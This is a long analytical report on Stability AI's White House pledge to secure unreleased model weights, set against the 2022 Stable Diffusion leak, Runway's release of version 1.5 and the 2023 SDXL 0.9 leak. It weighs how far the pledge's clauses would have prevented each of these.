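# Stability AI's promise to protect unreleased model weights, and its open releases

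## The first Stable Diffusion release and the leak before it, August 2022

In September 2023 Stability AI, a London company that makes image-generating AI, promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased model weights from theft and from insiders. This was one of eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The company was known for publishing weights that anyone could download, which raises the question of which weights it still had to protect and how well it could protect them.

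### Weights, checkpoints and ways of sharing them

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described the process in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against the company. The weights start as random values, and the training procedure adjusts them repeatedly as the network works through its training data, to meet a target set by engineers. Stable Diffusion, the model in dispute, starts with an image of pure noise and removes the noise step by step until it has a picture that fits a written prompt. Running it requires no training data, so anyone with the weights and the code has a working model. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)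 called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

The first Stable Diffusion came in four checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), numbered 1.1 to 1.4. According to its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model, continued training from 1.1 to make 1.2, then started two separate runs from 1.2. A run of 195,000 steps produced 1.3, and a run of 225,000 steps on a different selection of images produced 1.4. Researchers received 1.3 and the public received 1.4, so the two groups had closely related models.

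A developer can share a finished checkpoint in several ways. With open weights, it publishes the file for anyone to download, usually under a licence. Under gated access, it gives the file only to applicants it approves, such as researchers, either before a public release or instead of one. An API-only model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests and receive results through an API, a software interface. Stability AI also released Stable Diffusion 1.6 this way, on its own platform, in November 2023, and had not published the weights when the High Court of Justice ruled two years later.

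OpenAI kept the weights of DALL-E 2, the leading image generator of spring 2022, which let it take steps against misuse. According to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, OpenAI filtered prompts and images, made users sign up and explain themselves, suspended those who repeatedly entered suspicious prompts, and kept patching the system as problems appeared. The three writers knew of no clear case of anyone using DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive pictures.

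None of this holds once the weights are published. A developer can take down its own download page, but people who already have the file can keep it or host it elsewhere, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) there is no way to withdraw every copy. The developer also can't make anyone install a repaired version. A Stability AI press release put downloads of the open version of Stable Diffusion above 200,000 by mid-October 2022. The High Court of Justice took this figure from a TechCrunch article of that month.

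The file is also small. The project's description on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists 860 million parameters for the image network and 123 million for the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers the image network can use. At two bytes each, these 983 million parameters take up about 2 GB. At four bytes each, the default in the CompVis model card, they take up about 3.9 GB. Neither figure includes the autoencoder, which converts between ordinary images and the compressed form in which the network works. Either way, the file fits on a memory stick, and a home connection of 50 megabits a second can transfer 2 GB in a little over five minutes.

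A thief could also use the stolen model without a data centre. Stability AI advertised that it ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory. A week after the public release, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the model differed from DALL-E in that "they released the whole thing."

### Who made the model, and who held the weights

The design of Stable Diffusion came from academic work by CompVis, a group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich that had earlier been at Heidelberg, not from Stability AI. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video and images, worked on the paper behind it, which appeared in December 2021. The paper's method runs the noise-removal process on compressed versions of images instead of on every pixel, which takes far less computing power. CompVis was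 publishing model weights before Stability AI was. It released the code and weights of its own first model the day after the paper came out, and an updated version in April 2022. Both sides in the Getty case agreed that Stability AI was not responsible for that model.

Stability AI contributed computing power. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, agreed with Rombach that he and a second CompVis researcher could use a cluster of processors that Amazon Web Services supplied to the company. The CompVis model card lists 256 high-end A100 chips and 150,000 hours of use. If those are chip-hours, training took about 24 days, which fits the company's statement that it had run "over the last month".

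This arrangement divided control of the weights. The licence for the public release named the copyright owners as Rombach, Esser "and contributors", with no mention of Stability AI. The files were on CompVis pages at Hugging Face and GitHub, a code-sharing site. Internal messages in the court record show that on 26 July 2022 Mostaque was planning to release the model on both CompVis's and Stability AI's GitHub pages. They also show him passing on Rombach's and Esser's wish for a permissive Apache licence. On release day, Stability AI had no GitHub page for the model, and the company's announcement linked to CompVis.

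Getty argued that Stability AI was nevertheless behind the publication. The High Court judge disagreed, finding that the company had collaborated on the model, paid for the computing and publicised the launch, but that its links to the CompVis pages only directed people to the files. She was deciding liability for infringement, so her ruling doesn't settle who could have stopped a leak. It does suggest that Stability AI didn't control the model alone. The company had a large say in when the model came out, but Munich researchers, a Runway employee and an outside hosting site all had a part in handling it. Control was divided again that October, when Runway released version 1.5.

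Mostaque seems to have seen some of the danger three weeks before a checkpoint was spreading ahead of launch. In the July exchange, a colleague from LAION, the non-profit that assembled the training data, asked why they should not release another version immediately. Mostaque replied that he did not "trust model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch", and that after launch it would be fine. He may have meant only that too many versions would muddle the announcement.

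Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, raised a different worry on 8 August. He feared that someone might use the open model without its safeguards to generate "horrible things" and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion, and that the public would not distinguish the unfiltered model from Stability AI's filtered service of the same name. He suggested releasing the academic version under another name, but the collaborators kept the same name for both.

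### From a thousand researchers to 4chan

On 10 August 2022, Stability AI began the first stage of the release, which was limited to researchers. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* linked to the code and said Hugging Face would host the weights "once you get access". ActuIA, a French AI news site, put the number of researchers at about 1,000. Another 10,000 or more beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day through a server on the chat platform Discord, which gave them images but not the model.

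The researchers who received the weights accepted strict terms. In *stable diffusion*, an undated change to the project's code, Rombach limited the weights to research and forbade recipients to pass them on "directly or indirectly" without the authors' explicit consent. The accompanying notes offered checkpoints 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with a warning that the training data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products without further safety measures. Once approved researchers had downloaded a checkpoint, little besides that written promise stopped them from sharing it.

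Soon after the gated release, and before the public one, somebody posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, is dated 17 August, a week after the gated release. It lists Stability AI as both the deployer and one of the parties harmed.

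The 17 August date for the leak calls for some caution because the entry rests on a single press report, TechCrunch's "Deepfakes: Uncensored AI art model prompts ethics questions". Casper and colleagues place the leak "a few days" before 22 August, which is consistent with that date. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of how developers release models, places it 12 days after the first hosted release. Counting from 10 August gives 22 August, the day of the public release, so either the 12 days start from earlier beta testing or they mistakenly run to the launch instead of the leak. The sources agree on the order of events, and 17 August is the best available date.

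Nobody has publicly established who leaked the file. The AI Incident Database, Casper and colleagues, and ActuIA do not name anyone. The public evidence is consistent with an approved researcher breaking the terms, a collaborator with earlier access passing on a copy, or an outsider getting into somebody's account. The three accounts also do not identify the leaked checkpoint. It was most likely version 1.3, because the company's public release post named that version as the model researchers had received.

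Stability AI released Stable Diffusion publicly on 22 August. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company wrote that it had been "working hard to ensure a safe and ethical release" and thanked its partners' legal, ethics and technology teams. The announcement did not mention the leak.

### What the public release added, and what the leak cost

The public release of version 1.4 added a new licence and a safety classifier, a program that checks generated images and removes unwanted ones.

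The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass the licence on too. The terms it replaced were stricter on this point and gave researchers no right to redistribute the weights. People who downloaded the leaked file from 4chan had never applied for access, and terms of this kind had little force even against those who downloaded the official copy. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' release choices affect misuse, calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for a model with open weights.

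The classifier was a more substantial difference, but according to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), the research release did not include it until three days before the public release, or about 19 August. If the 17 August date is right, the model leaked before the classifier was added. The classifier was separate software, packaged with the weights, that inspected the model's output. Stability AI told users that they could readily adjust its settings, and Casper and colleagues pointed out that users could switch it off and that it did not work very well when it was on. Anyone who wanted an unfiltered model on 23 August could legitimately get a slightly newer version by downloading the official files and disabling the classifier.

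According to Casper and colleagues, Hugging Face briefly required people to sign up for the model with an email address and a reason for wanting it, then dropped the requirement in September. They thought the restriction "mattered very little" because copies were already in circulation.

The leak gave the public the weights about five days early. It harmed the people whose faces 4chan users put on pornographic images in those days, even though the official release soon followed. But most of what came later would have happened without the leak. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) traces the quick spread of AI-generated pornography, some of it depicting real people without their consent, to the public sharing of the weights, which let users get round the filters. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth made it possible to adapt such models to a particular person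 from three to five photographs, so users could make images of private individuals as well as celebrities.

The leak also reduced the time available to look for problems while few people had the model, which is the usual reason for releasing in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* treats the episode as a failed staged release, and notes that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months. Stability AI had allowed twelve days, which would have been too short for much study even without a leak. On 18 August, the day after the reported leak, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) still put the public release "in the coming weeks", but it came four days later. There is no direct evidence that the leak made the company release the model sooner, and Casper and colleagues describe 22 August as the planned date.

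The leak did Stability AI little harm because the company was about to give the model away. If it had meant to keep the checkpoint on its own servers, as it later did with version 1.6, one upload to a message board would have made that permanently impossible.

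## Runway's release of version 1.5 and the SDXL 0.9 leak, October 2022 to July 2023

On 20 October 2022, two months after the first public release of Stable Diffusion, Runway published the weights for version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page without Stability AI's agreement. Runway researcher Patrick Esser had helped design the model. Stability AI called the release a leak and asked Hugging Face to remove the file, then withdrew the request, apparently within a day.

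### The takedown request

Runway released version 1.5 openly. The edit history of Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) shows that a Hugging Face staff member created the page's description and made four of the six edits on the first day. Hugging Face had also added another Runway checkpoint, which filled in missing parts of a picture, to its own software library and announced it as the official Stable Diffusion model for that task. Its staff evidently considered Runway a legitimate publisher.

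Stability AI then asked Hugging Face to remove the model. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, made the request public in *Legal issue(s)*, writing that Stability AI was "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and didn't know what agreements the two companies had, if any. It therefore marked the page as having disputed rights, kept open the option of disabling it, and asked both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

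Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that version 1.5 continued the work that Esser and Rombach had published the year before, and that it carried the OpenRAIL-M licence, as the August release did. He denied any breach and thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model".

Stability AI did not answer in the thread. A participant reported that Mostaque had announced the reversal on Discord, and julien-c closed the discussion with a note that the company's legal team had withdrawn the request, but did not give a reason. One participant guessed that Stability AI had misunderstood the licence or mistaken the file for a different model, and had then anticipated bad press. Another joked about copying the whole repository while reading the argument, so a removal would probably have come too late.

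CompVis had thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation" on its code page in August, as the High Court of Justice recorded in the Getty case, so the phrase was not new when several readers took it as a taunt. At that trial, Stability AI's lawyers similarly called the company's spending on versions 1.1 to 1.4 purely speculative and said that nothing seemed to have come back "other than goodwill". They were defending the company against liability, so they had a motive to play down its hold on the model, and they were not discussing version 1.5. Still, if Stability AI expected only goodwill in return, it had a weak claim to own version 1.5, unless it had a firmer agreement with Runway about that checkpoint.

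### Why Stability AI was holding it back

Stability AI's announcement of 22 August had led users to expect further versions, and by October some were complaining that the company had been promising 1.5 for weeks. Participants in the thread shared an article about the delay, and one concluded from it that Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, was the cause.

Eshoo had put pressure on the company. On 20 September, the date given by Vote Smart, a site that collects politicians' public statements, she wrote to the National Security Advisor and the acting head of the White House's science office. She called the August release unsafe and described pictures of beaten Asian women and pornography of real people that users had made with the model. She said Stability AI had taken "no discernable steps" against misuse before releasing it. She asked the White House to consider restricting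 such models under export controls, the rules that limit the transfer abroad of technology with military uses.

Eshoo sent a second letter on 18 October, two days before Runway's release. According to DataGuidance, a legal news service, it was mainly about AI and biological weapons but mentioned Stable Diffusion again. She announced it only on 25 October, so people arguing in the thread on the first day were probably reacting to the September letter.

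Stability AI's next release is some evidence that the company was worried about misuse. For version 2.0, released on 24 November, it used an automatic detector to filter sexual material from the training images. The description of the 1.x checkpoints had included a warning about adult material but no mention of such a filter. The change is consistent with the company wanting time for safety work, but it doesn't prove that Eshoo's letters delayed version 1.5.

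Participants disagreed about whether waiting would have done any good. Some thought Runway's release would provoke Congress into restricting open models altogether. Others replied that version 1.4 was already public, that its users had quickly learned to switch off the safety filter, and that people would keep using it if its successor were more restricted. The second group had the better case on the immediate risk of abusive pictures, because anyone who wanted to make them in October 2022 already had a closely related model, whether or not 1.5 was released.

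### What the licence allowed

One participant argued that version 1.5 could not be stolen. Its developers had made it by continuing to train version 1.2, which was public under OpenRAIL-M. That licence defines any modification of the model as a derivative, including a new model that starts from its weights. It also gives every recipient a permanent, free right to copy and distribute the model and its derivatives. On this reading, anyone could distribute 1.5, regardless of who had trained it or whether they wanted it published.

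The argument works for copies of a model that is already public. People who downloaded 1.5 from Runway's page received it under the licence and could host it elsewhere, as long as Runway had the right to license it. Runway could also have downloaded version 1.2 in August, trained it further on its own machines and published the result without asking Stability AI.

But permission to share a file does not include a right to obtain it. The clauses that the participant quoted do not require people who train a derivative to publish it, or entitle anyone else to take it from their computers. A company can build on an open model and keep its own version private. The participant applied the same reasoning to the models of NovelAI, an image service that had built on Stable Diffusion and whose own files had leaked. If that reasoning were right, no company could have a private model derived from an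 open one, and anyone who stole a copy would be acting within the licence.

Runway had a better argument, because its employee Esser was a named copyright owner of the August checkpoints. If the same people owned version 1.5, Esser had a stake in it and Stability AI had no documented stake. But in many countries, one co-owner of a work cannot license it without the others. Rombach, the other named owner, joined Stability AI as head of research that autumn. There is no public record of whether he agreed to Runway's release.

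If Runway had promised by contract to wait for Stability AI's approval, it would have broken that promise by publishing, even if it owned the weights outright. Stability AI could then have pursued Runway, but the contract would not have bound the strangers who had downloaded the file. Some participants in the thread assumed such a promise existed, but neither company produced one there. Stability AI's quick withdrawal suggests that it had no clear written right to rely on, though this is weak evidence because the company was also facing considerable anger from its users.

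Based on what is public, it is doubtful that the release of version 1.5 was a "leak". Stability AI had paid for the computing but had not secured an undisputed right to decide when the model was released. Its partner, Runway, had a copy, a plausible claim to the model and a reason to publish it.

### Who released which version

The Getty judgment did not decide who owned version 1.5 or whether Runway was entitled to publish it, because Getty had dropped that version from its claim before trial. The High Court of Justice did call it an "unofficial" version. The judge's ruling on who published the August weights covered only versions 1.1 to 1.4. Both sides accepted that Stability AI was responsible for the later versions in the case, which were the 2.x series, the larger SDXL models and version 1.6. In mid-2026 a legal database's summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*,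 listed an appeal as pending.

Stability AI later stopped treating version 1.5 as a leak. In March 2024, it submitted *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) to a US government consultation on open models. In a footnote, the company wrote that Runway released version 1.5 and maintained the model's page. It dated its own "exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion to late 2022, starting with version 2.0.

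Stability AI had much firmer control over version 2.0. It published the model on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, under a licence that named it as a copyright owner. It had also trained the model from scratch, so nobody could call it a derivative of the 1.x checkpoints. It is unclear whether the quarrel with Runway prompted any of this, since training a new model takes time and the company may have started before October.

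Runway eventually took its copy down. A notice to other users by muhammad-mujtaba-ai, *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, dated the removal to August 2024, and by April 2025 Runway had no public models left on Hugging Face. Other users still offered the weights. ZXC172 posted an archival copy as *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and flishh posted another, under *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, with a notice that it had no connection to Runway. The participant's reading of OpenRAIL-M does apply here, because these users were passing on a published model and Runway could not cancel their permission by deleting its page.

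### The SDXL 0.9 leak

The next unplanned release was of SDXL 0.9, a model that clearly belonged to Stability AI. The company announced this test version of a larger image generator in late June 2023, and again gave the weights to researchers before the public. Everyone else could use the model through the company's Clipdrop website and, from 26 June, through its API and DreamStudio service. Researchers had to apply for the weights through Hugging Face, logged in with an academic email address. Stability AI described this as a limited period for collecting feedback and refining the model, and aimed to release version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

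Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* was far stricter than OpenRAIL-M. It gave each recipient a personal licence, which they could not pass on, to use the weights for non-commercial research only. Recipients could not distribute, publish or host the weights, or anything derived from them, without the company's written consent. Any breach ended the licence automatically. The copyright notice named only Stability AI. A recipient who uploaded the file could not have relied on the arguments made the previous October, that the licence allowed it or that someone else owned the model.

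The SDXL 0.9 weights leaked anyway, and in July 2023 a 91.3 GB torrent of them was circulating. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so a company has no central copy to remove. On a home connection of 50 megabits a second, the download would take about four hours.

The torrent's size is a clue to where the files came from. Stability AI said the whole system had 6.6 billion parameters, divided between a base model and a second model that adds fine detail. That many parameters would take up about 26 GB at four bytes each, or about 13 GB at two. The torrent was more than three times the larger figure, so it must have contained several copies of the weights or a lot of other material. The research page offered the base model in a reduced-precision format as well as the standard one. Somebody may have copied everything on the researchers' download pages, though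 a person inside the company could have assembled the same collection.

Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak, and the possibilities are similar to those for the August 2022 leak. The academic address was a weak check because it showed that applicants had university accounts but not what they would do with the file. Like its predecessor, the model ran on a consumer graphics card, in this case one with 8 GB of memory.

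Stability AI got at least one copy of the leaked model removed. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member multimodalart told a user that the company had found its property among the files on the user's page, and that the page would be made private until the leaked model was gone. The user deleted the SDXL folder, and multimodalart closed the case. The notice doesn't give a version number, but 0.9 is by far the most likely version, because SDXL 1.0 was soon free for anyone to download. Hugging Face had been more cautious with Runway's version 1.5 page, which it only flagged. Multimodalart had written most of that page's description nine months earlier. Runway could plausibly claim to own what it had posted, while the user with the SDXL folder made no such claim.

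Stability AI's staff reacted mildly to the leak in public. They were about to publish a better version themselves, and on 26 July they released SDXL 1.0, with weights that anyone could download under an OpenRAIL licence. This was later than the mid-July target, so the leak doesn't seem to have hurried them. People who used the torrent got an unfinished model less than four weeks before the finished one came out. The company lost some control over its test period, because people outside the research programme could examine and modify a version it was still refining.

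## What the September 2023 pledge required of a company that publishes its models

On 12 September 2023, seven weeks after it published SDXL 1.0, Stability AI accepted the White House's eight voluntary commitments, as did Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a similar set in July. The third commitment in both sets, the weight-security pledge, was about protecting weights from cyberattacks and insider threats (people with legitimate access who might take or publish them).

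### The pledge, clause by clause

The companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of covered models as "core intellectual property for their business". This is an easy promise for a company that sells access to its models and never shares the files. But Stability AI (2023) had described itself as "committed to releasing these models openly" in a submission to a House of Representatives committee that May. The pledge therefore required it to closely guard weights it usually planned to publish, until it released them.

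The White House text lists three measures that follow from this promise. One requires the company to limit access to people "whose job function requires it", which would include an engineer who trains the model but not a salesperson. The rule is less clear for outsiders, such as the academics who received SDXL 0.9 before the public did, because they studied models as part of their jobs but didn't work for Stability AI.

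The company also has to run "a robust insider threat detection program", with protections that match those for its most valuable trade secrets. Because the standard depends on the company's own practices, a company that guards its other secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still comply.

Finally, the company has to store and work on the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to make an "unsanctioned release" less likely. The pledge doesn't define "appropriately" or list any required controls. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on the commitments, therefore uses its own criteria. It gives credit only for controls on the weights themselves, not for general cloud security or limits on access to code and data. That is a fair reading of a pledge about weights, but a company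 could argue for a looser one.

Because the promise is to reduce a risk, a leak would not automatically break it. Kahn (2023), Fortune's AI editor, took a stricter view of the July version. In *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, he wrote that a repeat of the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA, allegedly through a research partner, "would clearly violate the pledge". A repeat would be evidence of weak protection, but the security measures matter more than the outcome, because a company with good security can still have its weights stolen and a company with terrible security may avoid theft by luck.

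The measures are also hard to check. The White House announced that the companies had chosen to act "immediately", but the text sets no deadline for putting the measures in place and provides for no audit. The companies promised public reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, but not on how they protect weights. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any way to monitor the commitments a "key design flaw", and Kahn thought the administration could do little except publicly shame a company that drifted from its promises. The commitments also have no fixed end date, as the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

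### Which models the pledge covered

The July and September versions of the weight-security pledge are word for word the same, but they apply to different models. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, covers only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text, which Stability AI accepted, covers models that beat the signing company's own "current most advanced model".

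The change mattered a lot for a company of Stability AI's size. Its language models were far behind GPT-4, so under the July clause it could have kept building them for years without the pledge covering any of them. A new image model would have been covered only if it beat every image generator then on the market. Under the September clause, the pledge covered a new model if it improved on the company's own earlier work.

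The September text is also looser because it has an added sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities depend on their role, and that how they manage risk depends on what each system can do. Stability AI could reasonably cite this sentence to justify lighter security for an image generator than OpenAI would need for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

SDXL 1.0 was the newest major version of Stable Diffusion, the company's flagship family, so it is the natural benchmark for working out what the pledge covered. The pledge applied to successors that were better than SDXL 1.0, but not to SDXL 1.0 itself, since it was the benchmark and anyone could already download it. The obvious candidate is Stable Diffusion 3.5, which Wang and colleagues treated as the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

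Suppose Stability AI starts training a successor to SDXL 1.0 in January, and a checkpoint first outperforms the older model in March. The company offers the new model through its API in May and publishes the weights in July. Taken literally, the pledge applies from March, because until then the new model is worse than SDXL 1.0. But nobody can know in January when that will change, so a careful company would protect the weights from the start of training rather than wait for test results.

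The API launch in May does not change the company's duty under the pledge, because the weights are still unreleased. The duty ends in July for the published checkpoint, but continues for any unreleased checkpoint from the same training run that beats SDXL 1.0, such as one without the final safety tuning.

The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, SDXL 1.0 remains the benchmark for images indefinitely, and every better model is covered until its weights are public. If the benchmark moves as the company improves, a new model drops out of scope as soon as it is finished, just when it is most worth stealing. This is because the clause compares a model with the best one the company has "produced", released or not, and the new model can't be more powerful than itself. The July clause avoids this problem because it refers to models already released. The White House can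 hardly have intended to exclude a company's best unreleased model, so the sensible reading is either a fixed benchmark or a comparison with the model that the new one replaces.

Whether the pledge covers a smaller variant depends on the same comparison. A cut-down model that runs on a phone and makes worse pictures than SDXL 1.0 is outside the pledge, even if the company keeps it secret. A small version of a much better successor might still beat SDXL 1.0 and be covered. The text has no test for "overall more powerful", so people could disagree about a model that drew hands well and landscapes badly. Size is a poor guide because a later model can be both smaller and better, although Stability AI, when it launched SDXL 0.9, credited much of the improvement over its April test version to a higher parameter count.

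The pledge is harder to apply to the language, audio and video models that Stability AI was also making by late 2023. The September clause refers to a single most advanced model, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a music generator is more powerful than SDXL 1.0. The July text did have a separate benchmark for images, so it makes sense to compare each model with others in the same medium. But the company's first model in a new medium has no earlier model to be compared with, so one could conclude either that it is automatically covered or that it never is. Covering it suits the purpose of the pledge better, since a company's only video model is presumably valuable to it, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

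The pledge makes most sense for API-only models. Their weights stay unreleased, so the duty to protect them has no set end, and a theft would permanently end the company's control over them. But the scope clause probably excluded the company's clearest example, Stable Diffusion 1.6, which appears from its version number to belong to the older line that SDXL had overtaken. If it was less capable than SDXL 1.0, the pledge did not require the company to protect it.

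### Whether publishing the weights breaks the pledge

A company could promise to protect its weights and still publish them, because the promise was about "unsanctioned" release, and a company that decides to publish a model is releasing it intentionally. According to the White House fact sheet of 12 September, it was vital that weights "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". ETO's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the July fact sheet had the same sentence.

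The choice of signatories supports this reading. The White House accepted the pledge from Meta in July, after Meta had released LLaMA 2, and from Stability AI in September, after Stability had told Congress about its plans for open release. It would have been strange for the White House to ask both companies to give up a central part of their strategy without saying so. When Kahn asked Meta how the pledge fitted with its support for open models, a spokesperson repeated the company's usual case for openness. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later recommended against restricting the publication of weights for now. A different part of the government made that decision, so it is only weak evidence of what the White House meant in 2023.

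Stability AI evidently saw no conflict between the pledge and its open releases. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, it wrote that it was committed to "the safe development and safe deployment of open models", and that it had joined the White House commitments "to that end". Later that autumn its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, cited the commitments in written evidence to senators that was mostly a defence of open models. When the company joined a US government safety consortium, it listed them among its efforts to advance "open, safe and responsible AI". In the first two statements, the company did not mention the commitment to protect unreleased weights.

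The condition that companies consider security risks before a release is weak. It appears in the fact sheet but not in the pledge, and a company could meet it by considering the risks briefly and then publishing. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis of the July version for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted the lack of detail on how companies should decide whether to release weights. Kahn expected Meta to defend each new model release by saying it had considered the risks. Stability AI could do the same. Its separate promise to test major new models before release would constrain it more, but that promise also lacks a rule about which results should stop a release.

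So open release is consistent with the pledge, but it is doubtful that the pledge then achieves much. If Stability AI is going to publish a model in July, a thief who takes it in June gains only a month of early access. A foreign government or a criminal group could just wait for the release. Even keeping a model private may only delay access to similar capabilities. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) reports that an open model of comparable ability had followed every recent prominent closed one. A company that plans to publish its weights also has little commercial reason to spend money on guarding them, and the pledge adds no outside pressure to do so.

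Even a company that plans to publish a model has reason to protect the weights until release, because a leak could make the model public before months of safety work are finished. In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks called work on a model before its release the "first line of defense" against misuse. He wrote that Stability AI filtered unsafe material out of its training data, then evaluated and fine-tuned its models to reduce problems such as sexualised or racialised bias. He also warned that a raw model may be prone to bias, misinformation and toxic output before this tuning.

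Protecting unreleased weights does help safety work, but it helps some kinds more than others. Training data is filtered before training, so even a stolen checkpoint reflects that filtering. Tuning comes after training, so a checkpoint leaked early would lack it. But people can also undo tuning once they have the official weights, as Kahn pointed out about LLaMA, so a determined abuser loses little by waiting for the release. Stability AI's filters on prompts and images ran on its own servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy, whether stolen or official.

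A leak takes away a company's choice not to publish. Suppose testing in May shows that a new model is alarmingly good at making sexual images of real people. If the weights are still private, the company can retrain the model on different data, offer it only through an API or drop it. If the weights are on a torrent site, it can do none of these things effectively. This matters only if the company sometimes decides against publishing, as Stability AI did when it withheld version 1.6. NTIA also named it among developers that had released open models, "though not always their most advanced models". The pledge would gain only a few weeks' delay at a company that published everything on schedule, but it is considerably more useful at one that makes a real decision each time.

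### Would it have stopped the earlier escapes?

Three sets of weights became public without Stability AI's approval before it signed the pledge: the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, version 1.5 that October and SDXL 0.9 in July 2023. Runway published version 1.5 openly, and nobody has publicly identified who leaked the other two. Both most likely leaked through people who had received the files with permission, a situation that doesn't fit neatly with a pledge written mainly with hackers and disloyal employees in mind.

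In August 2022, about 1,000 researchers could download the model a week before it appeared on 4chan. Their terms forbade them to pass the file on, and the public release was still to come, so the weights are better regarded as unreleased and the 4chan upload as an unsanctioned release. Kahn treated the LLaMA leak the same way. On this reading, the pledge would still have applied to the weights after the company shared them with the researchers.

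A strict limit on access would have prevented a leak by an approved researcher, because no outside researcher would have had the file, but it would also have ended the research programme in that form. If studying the model counts as a job that requires access, the limit would have changed almost nothing. A detection programme would have had trouble too. Stability AI might notice an employee copying weights from its own servers, but it couldn't see what an academic did with a file on a university computer, and after a leak it would have had about a thousand suspects.

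The most promising measure was a secure environment, where researchers could have run and examined the model on the company's servers without taking the weights away. The beta testers on Discord were already using the model this way. Researchers would have needed deeper access than the testers had, and some work is much easier with a local copy, but they could still have done a good deal of testing. Secure storage would also have helped if the source was an outsider who had broken into somebody's account.

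None of the security measures would have done much about version 1.5. Runway had the weights because it had helped make the model. Stability AI had announced in August that the work "has been led by" Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach, so Esser's job plainly required access. A detection programme would have found a collaborator handling files he was supposed to handle. Runway also never signed the White House commitments, and Stability AI's promise could not bind it.

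The general duty to treat the weights as core intellectual property might have helped. A company that took this duty seriously would have agreed in writing, before lending anyone its computers, who owned the resulting model and who could publish it. Stability AI either had no such agreement with Runway or chose not to enforce one. By the time it signed the pledge, it had largely removed the problem for its main product by taking over the development of Stable Diffusion, as Brooks (2023) had told a Senate committee in July. The problem could return with any model it built with a partner.

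SDXL 0.9 is the closest match to what the pledge was meant to cover. Stability AI owned the model, called it the most advanced in the Stable Diffusion series and had not yet released it openly. People outside academia also had the weights. Civitai (2023), a website where people share image models, reported in a running guide to SDXL that "a number of testers and community creators" had early access. Civitai had a copy on its site and was keeping it closed until it had authorisation to open it.

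A strict access limit would have kept the file from most of these people, who could still have tried the model through Clipdrop or the API. Stability AI instead relied heavily on a licence agreement, which researchers accepted by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. The licence established that the model was the company's property, which presumably helped it get a leaked copy taken down from Hugging Face, but it did not technically prevent anyone from making a torrent.

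According to Civitai, the company then quietly let anyone download the weights on 9 July, under the research terms. Two days later people had to apply again, but the company was accepting every application. Stability AI chose to open the download, so it would not have counted as an unsanctioned release under the pledge, even though the planned open release was still more than a week away.

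## Stability AI's releases and security disclosures since the pledge

Stability AI continued to publish model weights after it signed the pledge, but it kept the weights of some newer models unreleased while customers used them through hosted services. It has since described its child-safety work and its protection of customers' data in some detail, but it has said very little about how it protects unreleased weights.

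### What it published and what it kept back

The company's video model, Stable Video Diffusion, came first. It turns a still picture into a clip of about four seconds, and Brooks dated its research report to November 2023. By March 2024 the company was calling it an open model, along with several models that build three-dimensional objects from a picture. Stable Audio, which makes up to three minutes of music or sound effects from a written prompt, was still closed. The company wrote in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that it intended to release open versions of its audio models "in due course".

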